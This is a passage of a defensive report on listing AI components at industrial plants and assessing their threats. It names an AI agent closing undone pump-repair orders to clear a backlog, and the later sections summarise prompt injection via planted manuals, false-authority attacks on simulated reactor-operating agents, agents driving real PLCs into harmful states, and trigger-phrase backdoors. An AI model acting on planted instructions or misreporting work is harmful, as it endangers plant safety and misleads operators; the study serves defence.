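Staff who walk through the plant can find unlisted equipment, such as a camera with image recognition, a small computer that a contractor left in a cabinet, or a vendor's gateway with its own mobile connection. They may also see a chatbot open on a laptop next to the operator's screen. However, hosted services leave little to see, and a controller with a built-in model looks like one without a model. Staff should note each device's catalogue number and firmware version to compare with the vendor's answers.

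Most of the cost of inspection is travel and escorts. A water company with dozens of unstaffed pumping stations can save money by having maintenance crews do the inspections on their normal rounds.

### Passive network monitoring

A passive monitor receives a copy of the traffic that crosses a network switch and sends nothing to the plant's devices. It can reveal a controller that contacts a vendor's cloud, or an unknown server that reads the historian every five minutes. It is also good for checking the direction of each data flow.

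Passive tools can miss devices that are inactive or connect only occasionally, according to *Asset Discovery in Critical Infrastructures* (Coppolino, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2025). They cannot detect a model that runs inside a controller and sends nothing over the network. Some tools also require changes to the network before they can monitor traffic. Coppolino and colleagues built a proof of concept that uses language models to interpret data from network probes and physical sensors. An operator who adopted such a tool would also have to list it in the AI inventory.

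Monitoring is the most expensive of these methods. In the SANS survey, 43% of respondents named budget as the main barrier to expanding their dedicated ICS/OT detection platforms. In the zero-trust guide, CISA and its partners warn that covering every network segment may cost too much, and that automated tools may give only partial results in highly segmented or isolated networks. They suggest placing sensors to cover the largest or most important segments. For detecting AI, the boundary between the OT and business networks is a good place for the first sensor, because most traffic between the plant and a hosted language model has to cross it.

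### Why active scanning is dangerous

An active scanner sends requests to each address on a network and uses the replies to identify what is there. On an office network, it may try thousands of ports on each computer in quick succession, and some requests are deliberately unusual because programs respond to them differently. Modern computers handle this easily.

An old PLC may not handle a scan well, because many older industrial devices have little processing power or memory to spare for unexpected messages. NCSC and its partners warn that a scan can make such a device slow down, freeze or crash. Even a short delay can matter, since the PLC has to run its control program on time. Coppolino and colleagues note that scans can interfere with control loops or trigger fail-safe mechanisms that stop the process. If the PLC at the water tank froze while the pump was running, the pump might keep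 running after the tank was full.

The zero-trust guide generally recommends passive monitoring. It allows active scanning on newer components, or with the OT protocols already built into the equipment, because devices already receive such queries from their own engineering software. It advises against typical active scanning without deep knowledge of the system, since it "may knock a legacy device offline". The NCSC guidance adds that the manufacturer of each device should have tested and validated the method. Operators should also scan during planned maintenance windows and tell their security team the date, time and scope, so that nobody mistakes an attacker's scan for the planned one.

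Scanning devices is rarely worth the danger for an AI inventory. A scan normally won't reveal whether a device contains a trained model. It may return the model number and firmware version, but staff can usually get these from a label, a configuration file or the vendor.

### Logs of outbound traffic

Firewalls and web proxies log the outside addresses that a company's machines contact, and staff can compare these with the addresses of known AI services. The joint guidance recommends collecting such logs and tracking outgoing data by device and identity. This helps staff distinguish between an engineer who occasionally asks a chatbot a question and a server that sends data to the chatbot every hour. The server is probably running an automated component, and staff should find out who set it up.

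Most companies already keep these logs, so they mainly need time to analyse them. They also need to take some legal care, because the logs record what individual employees do online.

The logs will not show AI use on a phone connected to a mobile network or a model that runs on a local server. They are also a poor way to find AI inside ordinary software. Digiworld's *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure* reports on Netskope research in which 64% of users in Europe used AI applications directly and 95% used applications with built-in AI features. When an engineer opens a maintenance report in an online document editor, the log entry may look the same whether a language model also processes the report.

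### Software and account listings

Device-management software can list the programs and browser extensions on office computers at almost no extra cost. Engineering workstations often aren't connected to it, so someone may have to check them by hand. These lists can show coding assistants and programs that run a model locally, which don't appear in outbound logs. They won't show a chatbot that staff use through a website.

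Lists of accounts are often more useful, because an AI agent usually needs an account to change anything. The administrator of the work-order system can list every account that created or changed an order in the past three months and find a responsible person for each. The same check works for the historian, shared drives and API keys, but it can miss an agent that uses an employee's account. The joint guidance recommends that logs record each AI under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines.

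Results from different methods will sometimes conflict. For example, a vendor may have said that a controller's built-in model works offline, while the firewall log shows the controller contacting the vendor every hour. NCSC and its partners advise operators to investigate such conflicts, have engineers check the documents, and consider each document's age. Even a careful search will miss some components, so the operator also needs to estimate how many.

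### Joining the plant's change process

The owner named in each record is the best person to update it, because that person approves changes to the component. Someone else should check the updates. The OT inventory guide recommends appointing inventory owners and assigning responsibility for both collecting and validating the data.

Most plants already have a procedure called management of change, in which several people review a proposed change before anyone makes it. According to the zero-trust guide, the reviewers consider whether the change is technically sound, whether it affects safety, whether the equipment can physically support it, and how it will affect operations and maintenance. A manager then authorizes it, and staff make a full backup immediately before and after any configuration change.

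The operator can add a question to the change request form asking whether the change adds, removes or alters an AI model or its instructions, data sources, tools or accounts. If so, the change stays open until someone has updated the inventory. In an emergency, staff can make the change first and update the record afterwards.

Fully reviewing every small change would take too long. The water company's engineers may add a pump manual to the maintenance assistant's sources every week, and they will soon stop reporting new manuals if each one needs five reviews. The company can sensibly require the full procedure for a new model, tool, account or write permission, and only a simple log entry for a new document from a trusted source. An engineer still needs to check documents from outsiders before they are added.

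### When the model changes and the plant does not

Management of change begins when someone at the plant proposes a change. The supplier of a hosted model can replace the version behind the same product name, adjust its safety filters or rewrite the supplier's standing instructions to the model. These changes don't start the plant's process because nobody there proposed them, so no one fills in a form. The maintenance assistant may therefore give different advice from one day to the next, even though its inventory record is the same.

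If the supplier offers a fixed version of the model, the company should use it and record the date the supplier will withdraw it. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of other changes. The company can also ask the assistant the same set of perhaps thirty questions every week, all with known answers, such as the maximum pressure for a particular pump. The wording of the replies will vary, so staff should compare the facts and the tool requests. A sudden rise in errors is a reason to treat the model as new and repeat the original tests.

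A model can also become less accurate without anyone changing it. CISA and its partners describe this as model drift, which occurs when a model receives data unlike the data it learned from. Changes to the production process can cause this. If the water company replaces a pump, for example, a vibration model trained on the old one may raise false alarms. The change form for the pump should therefore prompt staff to look up which AI components use data from the pump.

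### Common failures

Most failures leave traces that a reviewer can find in an afternoon.

| Failure | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff compiled the list once and left it | Almost all review dates fall in the same month, and recorded versions differ from those in use | Tie updates to the change process |
| Staff searched only purchase records | Every entry has an invoice, with no free tools or built-in features | Add interviews and outbound logs |
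| Managers treated a ban on chatbots as proof that nobody uses them | The inventory has no public chatbots, but the logs show traffic to them | Ask again without threat of punishment |
| Staff accepted a vendor's "no AI" without checking | The device contacts an AI service, or its release notes mention one | Return to the vendor with the evidence |
| IT and OT keep separate lists | The same assistant appears twice with different permissions, or each department thinks the other has listed it | Merge the lists and name one owner |
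| The owner has left | Messages about the component go unanswered | Add AI records to the staff departure checklist |
| Staff removed a tool but kept its account | An account still has write permission, but no current component uses it | Disable the account before closing the record |

### Protecting the inventory

A complete AI inventory would save an attacker weeks of work. For example, the maintenance assistant's record might show that contractors can upload manuals, that the assistant reads them, and that it can open work orders. From these three facts, an attacker could work out a way to attack the pumps through the assistant.

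The joint guidance lists asset inventories among the engineering data that adversaries value highly and that stays valuable for a long time. NCSC and its partners also warn that an attacker can combine facts that are harmless separately, and an inventory already combines them.

The NCSC guidance recommends giving access only to people who need the information for their work and requiring multi-factor authentication for the most valuable parts. If the OT network can't protect the file well enough, the operator may store it on the business network, with extra controls on who can export it. Suppliers and auditors should receive only the records they need, under a contract requiring confidentiality. A small utility can get much of this protection by putting its spreadsheet in a restricted folder and moving the account details to a separate file with fewer readers.

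The operator should also make sure that none of its AI components can read the inventory without good reason. If the inventory is on a shared drive that the maintenance assistant searches, anyone who can question the assistant may be able to see its contents. For the same reason, staff shouldn't paste the inventory into a public chatbot to tidy its formatting.

The inventory needs protection from tampering as well as disclosure. An attacker who can edit it could delete the record of a compromised component, and the response team might then leave that component running. Restricting write access and keeping earlier versions make such a change easier to notice and reverse. The team also needs to be able to read the inventory when the network is down, so the operator should keep a backup that ransomware can't reach and a recent printed copy in a locked cabinet.

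## Setting the scope of the threat assessment

An operator can't examine every AI component for every possible attack and fault, even with a complete inventory. Before the assessment begins, the operator has to decide which physical outcomes to prevent, which components and connections to include, which sources of harm to consider, and how closely to study each component.

In the zero-trust guide of April 2026, CISA and its partners explain how to model threats to OT in general. Put in order, their steps are:

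1. Identify the critical processes and the assets they depend on, including old equipment.
2. Combine the asset inventory, the results of vulnerability scans and the dependencies between systems to find weak points.
3. Identify who might attack, such as foreign states, criminals and insiders.
4. Analyse their possible ways in, such as an engineering workstation, a weak remote-access point or a supplier.
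5. Map how an attacker could move from there between systems, gain greater permissions and disrupt a critical process, including by crossing from IT to OT.
6. Rank the risks by likelihood and impact, and direct protective measures at the highest.

For AI, these steps also need to cover harm that a language model can cause when nobody is attacking it, because the agencies' examples of threat actors are all people who mean harm. They also need to cover model output that can reach the process through a person's decision, because a map of the network won't show that path.

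### Consequences: working backwards from physical outcomes

The water company should begin by listing perhaps five to ten physical outcomes it can't accept. These might include a day without water for the town, a chlorine overdose, a burst main, or a pump that starts while a technician is working on it. CISA and its partners also ask operators to account for cascading effects. If a hospital depends on the tank, even a two-hour outage may belong on the list.

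The threshold has to suit the operator. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) gives the typical threshold in US federal assessments as several hundred deaths or billions of dollars in property losses. Almost nothing that could happen at a small town's waterworks would meet that threshold. The briefing is by Tim Roxey, a former security chief at the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, and a working group of control-system suppliers. The International Society of Automation supported the group, but the briefing is not the society's official position.

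Existing safety studies contain most of the list. Many industrial plants have a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through the design one section at a time and asks what would happen if there were no flow, too much flow, flow in the wrong direction and so on. The team records the causes, consequences and safeguards for each case. Staff can copy the worst consequences from the study into the list. A small utility without a HAZOP can use its emergency plan and accident records, and ask its most experienced operators what worries them.

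The assessors then work backwards from each outcome. For example, the tank runs dry if the pump stays off while the town keeps drawing water. The pump may stay off because:

- a planner took it out of service,
- someone lowered the level at which it starts,
- the PLC received a false reading, or
- the PLC program contains an error.

For each cause, the assessors search the inventory for AI components that could bring it about. The maintenance assistant can open the work order that takes the pump out of service. The public chatbot that an engineer uses to correct PLC code could introduce the error into the program. The billing tool does not appear under any of the causes, so it does not need a detailed assessment. Idaho National Laboratory developed a well-known method on the same principle, called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering.

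Working backwards from disastrous outcomes keeps the assessment manageable, because a plant has only a few of them and they change slowly, while new attack techniques appear all the time. But this method misses any outcome the assessors haven't thought of, so they should also start from each component in the inventory and ask what its worst possible output could do.

Safety studies need some correction before they are used this way. HAZOP teams usually assume that equipment fails by chance and one item at a time, so they may dismiss a stuck valve and a dead alarm on the same night as too unlikely to plan for. But an attacker can cause both, and a single faulty model can cause simultaneous failures if twelve pumping stations use it. Many studies also count an operator's response to an alarm as a safeguard. If operators read their alarms through a language model's summary, that safeguard partly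 depends on the model.

### The boundary: five kinds of path to the process

The assessment should cover every AI component with a path to the process, wherever it runs and whoever owns it. This includes components behind a firewall or an air gap (the absence of any network connection). CISA and its partners warn that modern threats can exploit the false sense of isolation that such designs create.

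Direct commands are the easiest path to recognize. The AI component itself starts a pump or changes a setting, using a tool and an account that the control system accepts. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* rules out generative AI for autonomous control of high-consequence systems because it may respond differently to the same input. That is a good reason for caution, but a consistent model can also send a wrong command, and it will repeat the error whenever it receives the same input. The assessment should therefore cover any AI that can issue commands, including conventional predictive models.

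An AI component that only gives advice can still affect the process when someone follows that advice. Roxey and the suppliers accept generative AI in high-consequence systems if a human "command broker" makes the final decision. This makes harm less likely, but the component still belongs in the assessment because the person may simply accept its advice. In Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT*, Rob Demain of the British security provider e2e-assure warned of bypassed safety processes "when AI recommendations override manual checks". He cited no specific case, and his company sells security services. Assessors can judge the danger at their own plant by checking the inventory's entry on who acts on the output.

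A language model can also write control code or settings, such as a PLC program, alarm limits or a firewall rule, that an engineer then loads by hand. An error can stay hidden for months, for example until two pumps fail together and the PLC runs the faulty line for the first time. By then the engineer may have forgotten the chat. Attackers also target control code. In July 2026, US agencies updated the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) with guidance on detecting malicious changes to reusable code modules in Rockwell Automation PLC programs. A change to such a module, or a mistake by a language model that wrote it, can affect every program that uses it.

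Some components alter data that other systems use. Suppose the water company has a model that fills gaps in the flow readings before a leak-detection program analyses them. The model sends no commands and gives no advice, but if it fills a gap with normal-looking values during a leak, the program won't raise an alarm. Assessors can find such cases by following the inventory's links to dependent systems.

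Finally, a component can cause harm by stopping. The internet connection may fail, the supplier may withdraw the model, or the company's own security team may disconnect it during an attack. If a model has scheduled the pumps for three years, the company may have nobody left who can write a good schedule by hand.

### Whether staff could run the plant by hand

Operators may answer that they would switch to manual control. Assessors shouldn't count this as a safeguard unless staff have tried it for as long as an outage might last.

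The SANS survey gives a reason for caution, since only 15% of respondents said they could sustain safe manual production for more than 48 hours if they lost centralized control. As Zorz reported, another 34% said they were partially capable. In the smaller sample of security leaders, 62% expected to operate temporarily with manual controls during a complete IT compromise, but only 14% reported routine technical validation, such as safe simulated attacks.

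Hinton (2026) pointed out in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that seven vendors sponsored the survey and that several of them sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. They have an obvious interest in high incident figures, but less in the answer about manual operation. A more important limitation is that respondents judged their own plants, so some of the 15% may be too optimistic. The question also describes a harder situation than losing one AI component, which would normally leave the SCADA system running, so the figures don't show that 85% of plants would stop without their AI.

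Security Buzz's *AI Is Moving Into Operational Technology*, a summary of international guidance, mentions two fallbacks besides full manual control. One is a frozen setting, and the other is an isolated observation mode in which the AI can watch but not act. For the pump schedule, repeating last week's timetable is a frozen setting that staff could test on an ordinary day.

Some in the industry want governments to give more weight to this kind of preparation. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, argues that US policy on AI security must make operational resilience a central aim.

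### Why "read-only" does not put a component out of scope

Suppliers often describe an AI product as read-only, meaning it can collect plant data but not change anything. If that is true, the product cannot issue direct commands, but the four other paths remain. People can still follow its advice, load code it wrote, feed its output into another system or come to depend on it.

The description may also be wrong. Some older industrial protocols, such as Modbus, cannot check who sent a request, so a program that can query a controller can often write to it too. If the product only reads data because its supplier chose not to use the write function, an attacker who takes over the machine it runs on could still write to the controller. Assessors should therefore ask what enforces the limit. A one-way hardware connection is much stronger evidence than a setting in the product's own menu.

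Even when the limit holds, read access is valuable to an attacker. In NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), five US agencies report that attackers are using read access to controllers to understand their targets and prepare for later write operations. An AI tool that holds a copy of the plant's measurements, alarm history and maintenance records could save them much of that effort. Frequent queries can also slow an old controller, just as active scans can.

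A read-only component can be left out if nobody uses its output at the plant, no other system depends on it, and the data it reads would not help an attacker. A tool that summarizes published weather reports for the company newsletter would qualify.

The assessment also needs an outer limit. The water company can't inspect the data centre where its supplier runs the model, and speculating about the site's physical security would waste time. The company can follow each path outward until it reaches something it can neither examine nor change, record its assumptions about anything beyond that point, and consider what would happen if they were false.

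### Sources of harm, with and without an attacker

In April 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security divided AI risks to critical infrastructure into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design or implementation. This division still works as a checklist, although it predates most of the AI agents now on the market. The last two categories concern the components in the AI inventory, but attacks that use AI can affect any controller, including one at a plant that has no AI.

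Some events fit more than one category. If the maintenance assistant follows an instruction hidden in a contractor's manual, someone has attacked an AI system, but the attack works because the assistant's designers let it read unchecked documents and open work orders. Assessors gain little from debating which category applies, as long as they consider the event.

For each component, the assessment should cover outside attackers, insiders, suppliers and accidental errors. An outsider may steal the component's account or plant text where the model will read it. Insiders include everyone, including contractors, who can edit the system instructions, upload documents or approve the AI's requests. A careless insider can do as much damage as a malicious one.

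A supplier may cause harm by accident, for example by replacing the model with a version that misreads pressure units. Attackers can also use a supplier to reach an operator. CISA and its partners note that attackers have already compromised suppliers' software updates and abused the remote access that operators gave to suppliers. An attacker who gains access to a supplier's hosted model might affect many plants at once, so neighbouring utilities have good reason to exchange information about the suppliers they share.

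Error is the source of threat that conventional threat models are most likely to miss. Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to clear the backlog of overdue work orders, and the agent closes several for pump repairs that nobody has done. No one has broken in, and the agent has used only the permissions it was given. Asking who would want this to happen doesn't help assess the threat, so assessors have to ask how often it might happen and who would notice before a pump failed.

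### Attackers who use AI themselves

Attackers' use of AI mostly makes existing attack routes easier, so assessors should account for it when they judge how likely each route is, rather than in a separate part of the assessment.

The best evidence for industrial controllers is the Siemens advisory, which NSA (2026) announced on 19 August 2026. Paganini (2026), in *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks*, identifies it as CISA advisory AA26-231A and says it covers every generation of the S7 series, up to the S7-1500 safety controllers.

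According to the advisory, the attackers use internet scanning services to find S7 controllers that are exposed or poorly separated from other networks, and they exploit default or minimal login settings. They then run AI-generated Python scripts, built on a public software library, that can read and write a controller's memory, configuration data and program. The scripts imitate legitimate monitoring tools, so a security team may overlook them. The most targeted US sectors include energy, chemicals, food, manufacturing, and water and wastewater.

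The NSA and its partners write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attack scripts, but they give no measurements. They believe the attackers are probably gathering information and preparing to disrupt infrastructure later. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, points out that the activity so far has mainly been reconnaissance, development and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks.

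None of this requires the victim to use AI. If assessors once considered an attack on the pump's PLC unlikely because few people knew how to write to an S7 controller, they should revise that judgement. The list of unacceptable outcomes stays the same, however, and attackers still need a reachable controller with a known weakness.

*Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), an FBI warning of 5 December 2026, provides broader evidence that is less directly about industrial equipment. The FBI reports that attackers are using ARTEX, a framework for automated penetration testing, and similar AI tools to automate several phases of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to data theft. Since at least October, such campaigns have targeted organizations worldwide in multiple critical infrastructure sectors. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI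 cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, noted that the FBI did not identify the attackers or say which US agencies they had targeted. The activity that the FBI links to its list of suspicious addresses involves login systems, APIs and a personnel system rather than PLCs.

The warning still matters for a plant, because many paths to the process begin in the business network. The FBI says that these attacks rapidly combine several minor misconfigurations to gain administrative control. It advises organizations to remove exposures on paths to critical systems first, instead of working through generic lists of severe flaws. This also supports starting with consequences, since an operator needs to know which systems are critical before it can find the paths to them.

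The FBI adds that attackers are hijacking service accounts and API tokens, the kinds of credentials that AI components use. It also warns that attackers can hide prompts in emails, invoices or customer tickets that an organization's own AI tools read. It wants any internal system that reads untrusted outside information to be designed so that it cannot modify records or change system settings without human validation. The maintenance assistant would not meet this standard, because it reads manuals that contractors upload and opens work orders by itself. The company could have an engineer approve each order or stop the assistant from reading outside documents.

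The FBI advises organizations to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, because automated attacks move faster than people. This advice needs care in OT, because a false alarm that might lock an office worker out for an hour could cut off a system that a plant's pumps depend on. Assessors should therefore treat automatic containment as another possible cause of lost function.

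### Depth: a short screening or a full analysis

A component needs a full analysis if a wrong or hostile output could lead to an unacceptable outcome before something independent of the component stops it. Other components need only a short screening.

A safeguard is independent if it would still work with the component, its data and its accounts all under an attacker's control. A mechanical float switch that stops the pump when the tank is full meets this test, but an alarm that relies on the same false reading as the model does not. A person can count as an independent safeguard, but only with enough time and a separate source of information. Roxey and the suppliers describe how engineers have protected certain extremely high-impact digital systems by placing around them a simpler, logic-based device that they could test completely. Such a device can justify a short screening if it guards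 against the outcome in question, so a float switch that only prevents overflow would not justify one when the concern is the tank running dry.

Components that can write to a controller or a safety system should always get a full analysis, because they may be able to change the limits meant to stop them. An "unknown" in an essential inventory field should count as a reason for fuller analysis until someone fills in the field, because otherwise the least documented components would get the least attention.

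*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* classifies AI by function instead. On the power grid, it would restrict AI that affects the balancing of supply and demand or the coordination of reliability, and assess other AI in generation, transmission and distribution. In nuclear plants, it would restrict AI in "safety-related" applications and assess AI in systems that are "important to safety". This approach is quick to apply where a regulator has already classified the functions. But some sectors have no such regulator, as the briefing acknowledges, and a component outside a restricted function can still empty a tank. Operators can use the classification to pick out obvious candidates for a full analysis, but it doesn't justify exempting other components.

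The table shows what each level involves. The times are rough guides for a plant of moderate size.

| | Short screening | Full analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Would something independent stop a bad output in time? | By which routes could the component cause each outcome, and how likely are they? |
| People | The component's owner and someone who runs the process | The wider group described below |
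| Time | Up to an hour | One to several days |
| Material | Inventory record and list of unacceptable outcomes | The same, plus safety studies, network drawings, account permissions, the supplier's answers and test results |
| Result | A short note with the reason, the date and the changes that would require another look | A ranked list of paths, with existing safeguards and any further measures |

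Assessors should also compare the screened components with one another. The demand forecast and the alarm summary might each pass screening because staff would notice a mistake in one by looking at the other. But if both read the same copy of the historian, one false measurement can cause errors in both, so assessors should fully analyze the two together.

### Who must be in the room

A full analysis requires expertise in both the process and computing. CISA and its partners call for OT engineers, IT architects and cybersecurity professionals to work together, and recommend semi-quantitative assessments that combine automated data with expert judgement. They also value people who understand both fields, such as an IT specialist who knows the plant's safety constraints.

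For the maintenance assistant, the group should include:

- an operator or planner who acts on its advice,
- a process or safety engineer who knows the safety study,
- the engineer who maintains the PLCs and their network,
- an IT administrator who can look up the assistant's actual permissions,
- the assistant's owner, and
- a manager with the authority to accept a risk or pay to reduce it.

The supplier or integrator should attend long enough to answer questions about the product but doesn't need to hear the full discussion of the plant's weak points.

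The people who work closest to the equipment are the easiest to leave out. In the SANS survey's smaller sample of security leaders, IT security staff had to take part in 83% of OT tabletop exercises (discussions of how to handle a simulated incident), and OT security staff in 71%. For plant managers and frontline engineers and operators, the figure was 58%. A threat assessment with the same attendance as these exercises would often lack someone who knows how the plant runs in practice, for example that the night shift ignores a certain alarm.

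At a small utility, three people may cover all of these roles. If only an outside contractor understands the PLC program, the utility should pay for that contractor to attend, because nobody else will know what the pump does when it receives a bad value.

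## How language-model components can be attacked or fail, and what tests have shown

Most people who carry out a full analysis will know pumps, controllers and networks better than they know language models. They need a list of what can go wrong with this software and some idea of how well researchers have tested each possibility. Recent evidence comes mainly from simulated plants, some with real controllers attached, and from agents working on ordinary websites.

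### The agencies' list of risks

In the joint guidance of December 2025, CISA and its partners list ten risks of AI in OT, and note that the list is not exhaustive:

- **Cybersecurity:** attackers can manipulate an AI system's data, model or software, for example through prompt injection, and so get around safety measures.
- **Data quality:** good sensor data is hard to collect across scattered sites, and a central store of it helps attackers choose their targets.
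- **Model drift:** a model loses accuracy when it receives data unlike its training data.
- **Lack of explainability:** staff may not be able to find out why a model made an error, which lengthens recovery.
- **Operator load and unnecessary downtime:** false alarms distract operators and can stop equipment for no reason.
- **Regulatory compliance:** the law may require an audit trail of AI decisions that is difficult to produce.
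- **AI dependency:** operators may miss what the AI misses, and forget how to run equipment by hand.
- **Interoperability:** the AI may not fit the plant's protocols and data formats.
- **Complexity:** extra parts make the whole system harder to troubleshoot.
- **Reliability:** AI can produce plausible but false answers.

The list can help a manager decide whether to buy an AI product, but it is too coarse for a threat assessment. It puts every kind of attack under one heading, although a planted document and a stolen password require different access and different remedies. It also has no entry for an agent that takes an action nobody asked for.

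### Prompt injection

A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so it may follow a command that appears in the middle of a pump manual. Developers train models to prioritize the operator's instructions, but this does not guarantee that a model will ignore the command. An attacker can place such a command in a document, maintenance ticket, email or alarm description. Nobody at the plant has to open the document, as long as the software passes the text to the model.

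An attacker needs to be able to put text where the model will read it, and someone or something must act on the model's output. The maintenance assistant meets both conditions because it reads contractors' manuals and opens work orders. The tool that summarizes the night's alarms could cause harm even without write permission, because text planted in one alarm's description might make the summary leave out another alarm, so that the morning shift doesn't learn that the tank is draining.

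The closest test to a control room is *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), in which teams of five language-model agents ran a simulated nuclear power plant while an attacker sent them messages. The attacker could pose as an outside body such as a regulator, a manager or maintenance worker, a supplier with a forged advisory or draft procedure, or another AI agent that the team consulted. The attacker could send up to ten messages per session and received limited feedback after each one. High-impact actions needed approval from a simple program that stood in for a human supervisor. An attack succeeded only if the simulated plant lost one of six critical safety functions, so the result did not depend on anyone's judgement of the text.

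In the main experiment, attackers succeeded in 23.7% of 574 sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5% of 574 against Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues then replayed 149 recorded attacks against those two models and two open-weight ones, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. The success rates were much lower, from 8.7% to 12.1%, and Haiku was the most robust of the four models despite having done worse than GPT-5.4 mini in the main experiment. Recorded attacks can't adjust to a model's replies, which may explain part of the drop, but the 149 sessions were also a curated selection, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable.

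In the replay, 50 of the 149 attacks defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. For example, Gemma's team lost a safety function in 7 of 18 sessions aimed at suppressing a pressure alarm, while GPT-5.4 mini's team did so in one. Changing a plant's model may therefore change which messages work against it, as well as how safe it is overall. Assessors should treat any test result as valid only for the model version they tested.

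The simulation also tested ten extra guardrails, such as a two-person rule and a check on who sent each message. With them, the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 mini fell from 27.1% to 20.2%. Against Haiku it rose from 36.4% to 38.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain. In one configuration with all the guardrails on, adding a second language model as a safety adviser cut the rate against GPT-5.4 mini from 20.8% to 1.4% but raised it against Haiku from 33.3% to 43.1%. In the logs, the Haiku adviser approved many requests based on false authority that the GPT adviser had vetoed. Each of these four rates comes from only 72 sessions, so a larger test might give different values, but they are still a good reason not to count a second language model as an independent safeguard.

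The percentages don't apply to a waterworks, because the plant existed only as text, without realistic reactor physics, and the experiment used small models whose makers have since released better versions. The attack methods transfer more easily, since any utility receives supplier notices and messages from people who claim to be in charge. False authority was the most effective strategy in the main experiment, succeeding in 37.8% of sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 54.2% against Haiku.

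### Corrupted retrieval data

A document can also do harm without containing any instructions. If someone changes the maximum pressure in a pump manual from 6 bar to 9 bar, the maintenance assistant may quote the manual correctly and still give the wrong limit. A filter that looks for hidden commands won't detect the change, because the false figure looks like any other number in the table.

Wrong information can enter a source that the assistant searches through an attacker with write access or by mistake. An engineer may upload the manual for a similar pump, or leave the old version in the folder after a new one arrives. The error then affects every answer that draws on the passage until someone corrects it. False readings in the copy of the historian similarly affect answers about how the plant is running.

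The false value reaches the process when an engineer enters it as a setting or a planner relies on it. Checking it against an independent source can stop it. CISA and its partners recommend training OT staff to check AI output with other sensors or their own senses, for instance by measuring a machine's vibration or temperature. Such checks work for a claim about a pump's current state, but to verify a pressure limit, the engineer has to look at the pump's nameplate or a copy of the manual that the assistant's users can't edit.

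### Misuse of an agent's tools and accounts

Prompt injection and stolen passwords both let an attacker use an agent's permissions, so the attacker can do only what the account and the receiving system allow. With the maintenance assistant's account, an attacker could issue a work order to take pumps out of service, but a technician would still have to carry it out. If the account could also write to a PLC, the attacker could shut down the pumps directly.

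In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) partly measured how much harm a language-model agent could do if it could reach a PLC. They connected agents to four commercial PLCs, made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, and told them to cause harm. The PLCs were real and ran working control programs, but a computer simulated the tanks and heaters. Tasks included overfilling a tank and overheating a process, and the agent had to keep the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds. It knew the PLC's network address and could see some of the process, but it didn't know which protocol the PLC used or which stored values affected the process. It could take up to 100 actions and had an hour to finish.

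The experiment tested five models on four controllers and four processes, with three attempts at each combination, for a total of 240 runs. The agents reached the harmful state in 75 runs (31.3%). GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, and the other four models each succeeded in between 5 and 15 of theirs. At least one attempt succeeded against every pairing of controller and process. On the Siemens controller, an S7-300 from the family that real attackers were probing in August 2026, GPT 5.5 succeeded in all 12 runs.

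In 98 of the 165 failed runs, the agent never obtained a valid reading from the controller. An attacker who takes over an agent that an operator has already connected to a PLC would start past that point, because someone has set up the connection and probably labelled the values the agent can use. These failures therefore should not reassure such an operator. In the 137 runs where the agent changed a value that the control loop used, GPT 5.5 went on to succeed in 38 of 40 and the other models in 37 of 97.

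Zhou and colleagues used real controllers and the makers' own protocols, so their results carry over to plants where an agent can reach the same equipment in the same way. The physical results carry over less well because the simulated processes were simpler than real ones and no operator was watching the screen. The agents were also told from the start to cause damage, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily an outsider could redirect an agent whose job is to help. However, the developers of several of these models have since released more capable ones.

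### A compromised model or supplier

An attacker may tamper with a model before it reaches the plant by altering a model file that operators download, adding material to the training data, or breaking into the supplier's systems and rewriting the standing instructions of a hosted model. Some tampered models behave normally until a particular phrase appears in the input. Ordinary acceptance tests won't find this, because the testers don't know the phrase.

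The attacker needs access to the supplier or to a website that distributes models, which is harder to get than access to a folder of manuals. The attacker can then reach the process only through the component's existing path to it, so a compromised assistant that can only give advice affects the process only if someone follows that advice.

A matching hash shows only that the operator has the file the supplier published, so it won't reveal changes an attacker made before publication. CISA and its partners also warn that a supplier's lack of openness could hide functions that make outside connections or change normal engineering workflows. Assessors usually can't inspect a hosted model. They can assume it may be hostile and ask what it could do with its current tools and accounts, which is more productive than estimating how likely a break-in at the supplier is.

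### Leakage of plant data

Plant data can leave through the questions staff type, through documents the software adds to those questions, or through a tool that sends messages or opens web pages. An assistant that searches documents with its own account may also show a contractor a passage the contractor has no permission to read. The supplier may keep the data it receives. CISA and its partners point out that measurements such as pressures and flow rates normally lose their value quickly, but may last much longer once a supplier has trained a model on them. A supplier based abroad may also have to obey a foreign government's orders.

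*PLCBench* offers a rough measure of how much plant data can help an attacker. When Zhou and colleagues showed agents more of the process's internal state, the share of runs that ended in sustained harm after a relevant change to the controller rose from 44.2% to 64.0%. The agents were watching live data, so an attacker with a month-old data export would probably gain less, but a description of which stored value controls which pump would remain useful for years.

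In *NRT-Bench*, attacks that tried to extract hidden instructions succeeded in about 10% of sessions. Lee and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the plant lost a safety function. A model can disclose its instructions without that happening, so this rate is limited evidence for their conclusion that the models protected their prompts well.

### Invented answers

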